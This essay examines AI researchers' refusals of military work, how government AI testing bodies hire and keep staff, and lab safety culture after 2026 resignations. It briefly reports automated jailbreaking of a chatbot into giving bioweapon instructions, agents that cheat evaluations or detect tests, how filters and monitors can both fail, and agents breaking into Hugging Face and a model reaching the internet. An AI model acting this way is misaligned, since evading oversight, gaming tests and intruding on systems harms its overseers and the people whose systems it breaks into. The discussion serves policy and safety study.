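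Some refusals are meant as a signal to other companies, the public or politicians. Anthropic's refusal may have had some effect in 2026, since OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's two limits. But Michael also promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model, and each supplier it adds makes the next refusal less disruptive. Google's exit from Maven left more room for Palantir, whose staff are much less likely to object. Refusals can therefore weaken the bargaining power of people who refuse later.

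Researchers who simply don't want to take part in something they think is wrong can accept every premise and still refuse.

### Where refusing is harder

Israel can compel technologists to serve because it conscripts most Jewish citizens and can later recall them as reservists. In March 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit whose phone surveillance led to Microsoft's restriction, was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. The unit had drawn on reservists who worked for companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Israel thus paid only reserve pay for skills it could hardly have afforded to hire, regardless of what those companies thought of the project.

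Conscription doesn't prevent dissent. In 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 announced that they would no longer take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. But the unit trains new recruits every year, so losing 43 people was unlikely to leave it short of staff. A soldier also risks more by refusing than a Google engineer does.

China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese researchers have no independent unions, and signing an open letter against a military contract could be dangerous. The lack of visible protest is therefore poor evidence that they approve of military work. In the 2019 conference survey, researchers educated in China, like other researchers, objected to autonomous weapons more than to the other uses of AI covered.

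A government can also get around researchers' objections by using technology from abroad. NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. When companies publish their models for anyone to download, China's military can use them without the companies' agreement, and the engineers who built them have no chance to refuse. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a Meta model whose terms prohibited military use.

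## Can governments hire enough researchers to test frontier AI?

Britain has hired more than 100 technical staff to study and test advanced AI, although it pays them much less than frontier labs would. The United States has a far smaller operation that keeps losing its leaders. The European Union has strong legal powers over the labs but is still hiring staff to exercise them. Moral motives probably help governments recruit, especially among people who see the job as a few years of public service, but they help less with keeping staff.

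### What the work requires

Testing a model begins with designing a test that measures the right thing. A model may pass a biology exam and still be no help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. A better test needs someone who understands how such attacks happen and someone who understands models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its technical jobs between research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers, who build the systems that run them at scale, according to its *Misuse Red Team* job notice.

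Testers must then draw out everything the model can do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave instructions. A tester who stopped at the refusal would have wrongly reported that the safeguards worked.

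Testers also need to attempt difficult tasks many times. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 10% of attempts, testers need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Better tools and instructions might also raise the success rate, so inexperienced testers will tend to underestimate a model.

Testers then have to read the record of the model's reasoning and actions, which can be very long for an agent, meaning a model that acts on a computer by itself. The agent may have solved the task, exploited a flaw in the test, or detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American testing centre, has published work on agents that cheat in evaluations, and AISI studies whether models detect tests. Software can search the records, but a person still has to interpret the results.

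The hardest part is probably judging a safety case, which is a lab's structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a lab might show that a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and that a monitor catches 90% of those that get through. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests succeed unnoticed, but if the same trick defeats both, the figure could be as high as 10%. A tester has to work out which figure is closer to the truth, often with less information than the lab has. In another notice, the AI Security Institute asks for people who can reason about uncertain scenarios like this and explain their findings to both researchers and policymakers.

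### What an existing team can do

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model show how quickly a government team can work. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. By late May, AISI had also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

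AISI may have begun testing before the announcement, so the work may have taken more than six days. It could also reuse tests it had already built, which is a big advantage of having a permanent team. But a test like this measures what a model can do to one particular network, not how often criminals would succeed against companies with good defences. The New York Times also reported that AISI's researchers don't learn how labs train their best models, which must make some safety cases hard to check.

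DSIT, the British technology department that AISI belonged to, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is about one a month since the institute began in November 2023.

### Three testing bodies compared

The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

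| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant staff | More than 100 technical staff | No published count found | 71 in the two main units, including non-technical staff |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million to $15 million | No separate figure found |
| Top pay for specialists | £145,000 | Just under $200,000 for most federal jobs | No figure found |
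| Nationality | Almost any, for technical jobs | Normally US citizens | Normally EU citizens |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No, labs cooperate voluntarily | Yes, since August 2026 |

The British staff and budget figures come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Its count of more than 100 technical staff is hard to reconcile with the New York Times's May 2026 figure of roughly 100 staff in total, unless the newspaper's figure was out of date. Money should not be the institute's main problem for now, because in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for it, nearly twice its yearly budget.

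The US centre gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to have more money, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing power. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, though the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it.

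Counts of the EU AI Office's staff vary depending on who is included. Forkast, a trade publication, put the total at about 165 in August 2026. Earlier that year, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. Some of these people are presumably lawyers and administrators, so probably far fewer than 71 could test a model themselves.

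### Government pay

AISI offers its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. A person in the top band receives a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles their pay. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, but none of the allowance, to their pension. This adds about £21,600, or 15% of the salary and allowance combined.

The top salary is worth about $195,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a researcher would need a moral term of 0.72 to leave a $400,000 job for that salary and 1.63 to leave a $1 million job. AISI couldn't close the pay gap with its present budget, since giving 100 specialists as much as the average OpenAI employee received in shares in 2025 would cost about £110 million a year.

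Britain's nationality rules probably give it an advantage in hiring. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. For example, Xander Davies, an American, helps lead its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses. The United States normally reserves federal jobs for its citizens, although NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements. The EU can recruit from its 27 member countries, but not easily from Britain, the United States or India.

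Clearances are a further obstacle. AISI requires everyone to pass a basic background check and strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. The counter-terrorism check and ordinary security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from California can therefore start testing models but may have to wait before working on anything secret.

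### Why some people take the pay cut

The New York Times reported that many AISI employees had turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". After studying at Harvard, Davies chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, which is a moral reason for taking the job.

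Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining AISI, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 people expected a valuation of about $900 billion. A $100,000 stake could have grown to more than $20 million over that period, ignoring dilution from new shares. Hogarth couldn't have known he would give up so much. He told the newspaper that the decision was "expensive" but still the right one.

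These people took the job, and people who have given up a lot of money usually describe the choice as service. But AISI also offers them access to several labs' unreleased models, freedom to publish, no pressure to build products, and priority use of government computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion in return. If AI researchers value publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, the moral term needed for them to leave a $400,000 job for AISI falls from 0.72 to 0.43.

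The sacrifice is also much smaller if it is temporary. A researcher who leaves a $400,000 lab job for two years in government at $195,000 gives up $410,000 before tax. If they can return to a lab at the same pay, that is about 10% of their income over ten years. For someone on $1 million a year, it is about 16%. Both figures are within the range of 4% to 25% that most studies of other workers found. A government can therefore attract people with fairly ordinary moral preferences, as long as they expect to leave. This works less well for anyone with a lot of unvested shares, who could lose far more than two years' salary.

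### Why others stay away

The US centre is a good example of how politics can discourage applicants. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been acting director since. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

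Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress the centre's findings. Their worry has some basis. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations. A researcher who would take an 80% pay cut to warn the public about a dangerous model has little reason to take the job if the warning might never be published.

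The centre continued to publish some work. NIST lists work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and the centre also assessed its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Anyone can download both models, so the centre didn't need their makers' cooperation. If the reported order was real, it may have applied mainly to American models, which a researcher worried about the frontier would most want to test.

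Researchers may also disagree with the centre's purpose. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas, which included spreading AI through the American economy, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. These aims may appeal to people who want to serve their country, but those who fear that companies are building AI too fast may not want to help them find customers. Most of the AI workers who rated NIST in the CSET survey viewed it favourably, but the survey dates from 2020.

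In Britain, researchers might object on moral grounds to AISI's closeness to the security services. In February 2025, the government changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security". Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it considered a turn towards military uses of AI. Adam Beaumont, the former AI chief of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later became AISI's interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, his appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security.

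We found nobody who publicly turned down or left AISI because it shares unpublished findings with intelligence agencies, though this might make researchers who refuse surveillance work hesitate to join. Looking for dangerous flaws in a chatbot is also very different from building a weapon, and AISI's link with GCHQ may have attracted specialists who would never have joined a purely academic institute.

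AISI's lack of legal power may be a bigger deterrent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. Its job notices advertise early access to models, so a longer interruption would have made it harder to recruit testers as well as to test models. A researcher who mainly wants to prevent disasters could reasonably decide that a safety team inside a lab has more influence.

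Slow hiring puts off even people who have no moral objection to working for a government. AI companies normally take about a week from application to starting work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Few governments can hire that quickly. In 2025, the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

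### How much does turnover matter?

We found no published turnover rate for any of the three bodies, but AISI's leaders have changed often. Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as its head, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete would take over. Irving, the chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who was research director, have both left those roles. Jade Leung, who led a governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). We can infer little from these changes about turnover among ordinary testers, because leaders may move more often than their staff.

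If 30% of a 50-person team left every year, the team would have to hire 15 people a year to stay the same size. If everyone were equally likely to leave, the average person would stay for about 3.3 years.

If each post stays empty for six months after somebody leaves, and each recruit needs another six months to become fully useful, then at any time six or seven posts are empty and about as many people are still learning. That leaves the team with only about 37 fully effective members. Filling posts in one month would raise this to about 41. Cutting turnover from 30% to 20% would help almost as much, but might be harder if most recruits only planned to stay for two or three years.

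Some turnover is useful, because a researcher who left a lab four years ago knows much less about how labs train models today than one who arrived from a lab last month. Departures do the most damage when the person leaving designed a test and is the only one who understands its weaknesses.

The effect of departures on public-interest testing also depends on where people go. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the EU AI Office, whose other early recruits included Simon Möller from Google and Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND. Peter Wallich, once a senior adviser at AISI, now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that trains safety researchers, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Departures from AISI like these leave the total supply of public-interest testers roughly unchanged. Governments add to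 that supply when they hire from labs and reduce it when they lose staff to them, although a former government tester may improve a lab's own tests. Nobody seems to have counted moves in either direction.

### Ways to hire and keep more testers

The technical allowance at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example of a special pay scale working. Britain could hardly have hired 100 specialists on base salaries of £40,000 to £75,000. The allowance may also leave some staff earning more than their director, since the institute's *Director AISI* notice offered its next head £100,000 to £162,500.

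Raising the salary limit for a few senior people would be fairly cheap. If AISI doubled its top salary to £290,000 for 20 researchers, this would cost an extra £2.9 million a year, or about 4% of its budget, and reduce the moral term needed to leave a $1 million job from 1.63 to 0.94. The main obstacle is political, because these researchers would earn far more than the prime minister.

Faster hiring has also shown results. Since 2024, the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment in Britain, has let AISI fill some specialist jobs without the usual open competition. It allowed a few exceptions at first, required technical and behavioural interviews, monitored how AISI used the exceptions and later allowed more. It has since extended the approach to other organisations. The Commission praised the scheme, but it was judging its own work and gave no figures for the time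 saved. People in a small field may also hire their friends, so the interviews and the publication of senior appointments are important.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight listings on its recruitment page in October 2026, and at least four of them only invited people to express interest in future jobs. This suggests that AISI wasn't desperate for staff, but the evidence is weak because one listing can lead to several hires.

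Secondments let a person work for the government while another employer keeps their job open. They avoid much of the pay problem if that employer keeps paying the person's salary. But a DeepMind researcher on secondment would have a conflict of interest in judging DeepMind's safety case, and rival labs would object to showing them unreleased models. Universities are a better source, because professors' salaries are closer to government pay and professors usually have less at stake in the result. We found no figures on how well secondments have worked at any of the three bodies.

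Conflict-of-interest rules make testers' findings more credible but can discourage people from taking the job. Matt Clifford, who designed the British government's AI strategy, resigned in September 2026 as chair of ARIA, a public research agency. An MP had questioned his plan to work for Anthropic while holding the post, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford was not a tester, but a tester who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a similar conflict when writing a report about Claude.

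A long ban on joining a lab after leaving government would remove this conflict, but a one-year ban could cost somebody with a $1 million job offer up to $1 million, more than twice what they would earn in two years at AISI's top salary. It would probably be better to make staff sell their shares in labs, as Hogarth did, and to take them off any work involving a company they are discussing a job with. In November 2026, the Civil Service Commission published a review of the rules on jobs after government, but it covers senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers, so most testers probably fall outside it.

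Governments can also rely on outside evaluators. In August 2026 METR, an American non-profit, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Organisations like METR and Britain's Apollo Research can set their own pay and hire quickly, and ministers can't dismiss their directors. These organisations suit researchers who want to work on safety but distrust the state.

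Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should help more such organisations develop. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, so people trained at one can start work quickly at another. They suggest that Britain's accreditation service could certify firms that meet AISI's requirements. They also cite a figure of 12,500 British jobs in AI assurance, but that includes checking AI systems of every kind, and the great majority of these people surely don't test frontier models.

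Outside evaluators mostly hire from the same small pool as governments, so they add capacity only if they attract people who would not have joined a government team. They also depend on labs for access and sometimes for fees. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may worry that the lab will choose somebody else next time, which is much less of a concern for a government with legal powers.

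### Staffing the new European and American checks

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. No other body has this authority, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said beforehand that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory. The office's work will increase again in August 2027, when the rules start to cover most models that were on the market before August 2025 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

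The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the EU AI Office's two main units during 2027, bringing them to 111 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise AI models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If 20% of the present staff left in 2027, the office would have to hire 54 people that year to reach 111, about twice as many as the 27 technology specialists the Commission hired for it in two rounds of recruitment in 2024. The new jobs are contract positions, which may discourage people who want a long career there but suit those who plan to stay only temporarily.

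The office can still do useful work while it grows. Only a few companies train frontier models, so it can concentrate on those, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Its legal power may also help it recruit, because its testers can act when a lab refuses to cooperate. But the office could easily demand more documents and models than its specialists have time to examine.

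On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. If each company needed ten people who can test a frontier model, the six companies would need 60 within four weeks, more than half the size of AISI's technical staff. They won't find that many unless they hire them away from existing evaluators or governments.

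The companies can probably meet the deadline anyway, because an audit doesn't have to include tests of the model. An accounting or cybersecurity firm can check whether a lab followed its own procedures, kept proper records and reported incidents to the right people. These checks are worth doing, but they won't show whether the procedures are any good. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

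Hiring enough researchers looks easier in the longer run. If governments and auditors together needed 500 frontier specialists, they would have to recruit about 2.4% of the 20,900 technical staff whom Zeki counted at ten companies. Even if most researchers preferred lab pay, the small minority who most want to make AI safe or serve the public could fill the posts. Governments would have to hire these people before another lab does, and let them publish what they find.

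## What happens to a lab's safety culture when worried staff leave or gather in one place?

When worried staff leave a frontier lab, the people who remain are less cautious on average, but in a fast-growing company new hires usually change the mix of views more than departures do. The resignations of 2026 drew enormous attention to AI risk. OpenAI tightened its safety rules that autumn, though its own accidents explain this better than the resignations do. Many of the field's most cautious researchers have gathered at Anthropic, which has still joined the AI race and had accidents. Their concentration there may have left rivals with fewer internal critics.

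### How departures and hiring change the mix

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom worry about safety, and in one year 50 of the worried staff and 40 of the others leave. The lab has lost a quarter of its worried staff but only 5% of the rest, so the worried share falls from 20% to 16.5%. This is selective exit, meaning that departures are concentrated among people who share a trait.

The lab then grows to 2,000 people. If one in ten recruits is worried, the worried share of staff falls again, to about 13%. It would have fallen to 15% even if nobody had resigned, so hiring accounts for about five of the seven percentage points lost. To get back to 20%, the lab would have to fill 23% of its new jobs with worried people.

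Meanwhile, the number of worried staff rises from 200 to 259, so an open letter could attract more signatures. For everyday decisions, their share of the staff matters more. If five randomly chosen people review a launch, the chance that at least one is worried falls from 67% to 50%.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI's technical staff have nearly doubled every year since 2022, by Zeki's figures. At that rate, people who were there three and a half years ago make up at most 9% of the technical staff, even if none of them left.

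Nobody seems to have published what share of any lab's recruits worry about safety. The share is probably falling, because the labs are hiring more salespeople and more people who come for the money. Anthropic's stock-market listing could also speed up the loss of its committed early employees by making them rich enough to leave.

Headcounts ignore influence, however. A safety lead who can delay a launch may matter more than 50 worried engineers who can't.

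### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised fifth.

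Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, estimated in August 2024 that about 14 of the company's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left within several months. If he was right, this was much faster than normal turnover at OpenAI, where SignalFire found that about a third of recruits left within two years. But the group was small, Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and OpenAI had other safety staff and later hired more.

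Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI also made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the terms within days. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

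In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. The group asked labs to stop silencing critics, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and that many dangerous things a lab might do aren't illegal. In 2025, California passed a law protecting some staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

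OpenAI's decision to drop its exit terms is one of the clearest cases of departing safety staff changing a lab's policy, because the company acted soon after the press report and had no other obvious reason to. The change made it easier for staff to leave and complain, but it didn't restore the team or its computing power.

### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to the software engineer Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Coxon chose Anthropic mainly for its safety reputation. He resigned in September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He gave up something by leaving, though far less than a long-serving employee would have. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving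 the industry.

Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, a point Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such powerful systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

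Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the risk, but one left and the other stayed. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. This is a problem for any measure of safety culture based on the share of worried staff, because a lab full of people who are frightened of a technology could still build it.

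Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic lost an internal critic, but Benton was about to join the non-profit METR, where he could use his knowledge of how a lab works to do evaluations that benefit the public. Selective exit does less harm when people like Benton keep working on safety.

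New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that October. According to a Chinese-language account on Huxiu, they knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some complained that managers listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them. If so, those employees had raised concerns internally without success before they left.

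Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more specific. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. He wanted labs to take the kind of care that nuclear plants do.

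OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't really answer Robinson, who was criticising the practice of improving safeguards after each failure. A better defence would be that real users expose problems no test would find. That argument is persuasive when the failure is a rude chatbot, but much less so when hundreds of agents break into another company.

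Labs also dismiss some safety staff. Bot Mutiny noted reports that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure. Even if the dismissals were justified, they might make colleagues more careful about whom they talk to.

### A letter that the bosses signed too

In July 2026, lab employees asked for outside help in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatures. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. These could include methods of checking that a rival has really slowed down. The signatories feared that once AI could do AI research, its abilities might grow faster than anyone's understanding of it.

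The letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

This makes the letter weak evidence of staff pressure. Anthropic employees risked little by signing a letter their chief executive had signed, whereas about half of the early signatories of February's letter on military AI hid their names. Even if all 1,171 of the letter's signatories were among the technical staff Zeki counted at ten companies, they would make up less than 6% of that group.

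It may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. A government could go further and make every lab slow down together, so that none would gain an advantage by racing ahead.

### Why did OpenAI tighten its rules?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

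The internet ban and the halt system closely match OpenAI's accidents. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, before either Coxon or Robinson resigned. Robinson's essay appeared two days after the second pause ended, so it can't have caused either pause, though he may have argued for similar measures while he was still there.

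The safety cases and reviews are closer to what he wanted, because nuclear operators use safety cases too. But researchers had been recommending them for years, and regulators were also pressuring OpenAI. On 16 November, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The suit came too late to explain the pauses, although OpenAI's lawyers had presumably seen the risk of one earlier.

Accidents can also make managers and the public take worried staff more seriously. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) recalled that he hadn't thought much of Coxon's resignation at first, but that it became a huge national story after the Hugging Face breach. An accident may create the will to act, while staff who have worried for years supply a plan. A similar accident at a lab with very few safety staff would make it easier to separate the effect of the accident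 from the effect of the staff. If that lab adopted similar rules just as quickly, internal pressure probably wasn't necessary.

### The case for leaving

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked his former students and colleagues to leave those companies. He argued that safety work inside them isn't slowing the AI race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. Each American company says it must win the race because only it will behave morally, and all of them say America must beat China. Bengio rejects both claims because he thinks none of the companies or countries is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to develop.

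Bengio also warned researchers not to trust their own reasons for staying. He wrote that he had spent years dismissing the risks, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing work he loved. The warning seems especially relevant to people whose shares are worth millions, but it doesn't show that their reasons are wrong. People outside the labs have motives too. Bengio, for example, founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and wants some of these researchers to join it.

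LawZero could hire a fair number of the labs' safety staff, but not most of them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, that would pay for 100 people for five years, with nothing left for computing power. Many who followed Bengio's advice would therefore have to find work elsewhere.

Bengio acknowledged that people inside the labs have much more information and more resources for making things better. He had told Fortune (2026) in January that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. Researchers who stay often make the same argument about themselves. Benton described their dilemma as a choice between continuing, which may mean taking part in enormous harm, and stopping, when less conscientious people may replace them.

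### The case for staying

On 31 October, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a long defence of staying. He argues against what he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried employees should quit and careful companies should stop, whatever their rivals do.

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks people should work for it but also prepare for its failure. In his Plan C, the race continues and the most safety-conscious companies get as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, they pause together to do alignment research with the help of their very advanced models. They then release a system they hope is safe just before a careless rival catches up. Plan C needs good alignment teams at the leading labs, so Alexander thinks mass resignations would weaken it while doing little to bring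 about a pause.

A made-up example shows when mass resignations would help. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% with a pause and 40% without one. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 45%. If resignations cut the 40% to 30%, they would have to raise the chance of a pause to 25% to keep the overall chance at 45%. If they cut it only to 38%, raising the chance of a pause to about 13.5% would be enough. So the more someone thinks safety teams accomplish, rather than being ignored by their companies, the more reluctant they should be to see those teams leave.

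In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a global pause may well not happen and that Plan C matters, but he thought reasonable calls to stop would probably help both plans. He also argued that quitting publicly raises awareness, and that making models more capable uses up time everyone needs. Coxon's resignation supports his point about awareness, since the announcement got more than 115 million views, according to Antonin. But public attention doesn't amount to a treaty, and later resignations will probably get less of it.

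Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's former chief scientist, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of stopping. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposed that a lab pause its capabilities work, move the staff doing it to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else paused. Such a lab would keep its staff and most of its lead, so the pause would do fairly little harm to Plan C. Irving admitted that a conditional pause also has a weakness, because managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were really responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

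In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on moral grounds that Plan C is in practice the same as an ordinary race, since each side thinks it is the good one and must win. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among careful companies his second. Alexander accepted that the careful companies might fail to pause. If they fail, the work that put them ahead will have brought the danger closer.

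I'd separate two kinds of staff here, which both sides sometimes run together.

Staying at a lab is easier to justify for someone who tests models or can block a launch than for someone who makes models more capable, because capability work helps only if the lab stops in time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk for years, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Few jobs outside a lab offer that kind of influence over a frontier model. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure probably slowed Anthropic somewhat and reduced safety very little.

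### When cautious researchers gather at one lab

Plan C works best if cautious researchers gather at whichever careful lab is ahead, and to some extent they already have. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon made the same move two years later.

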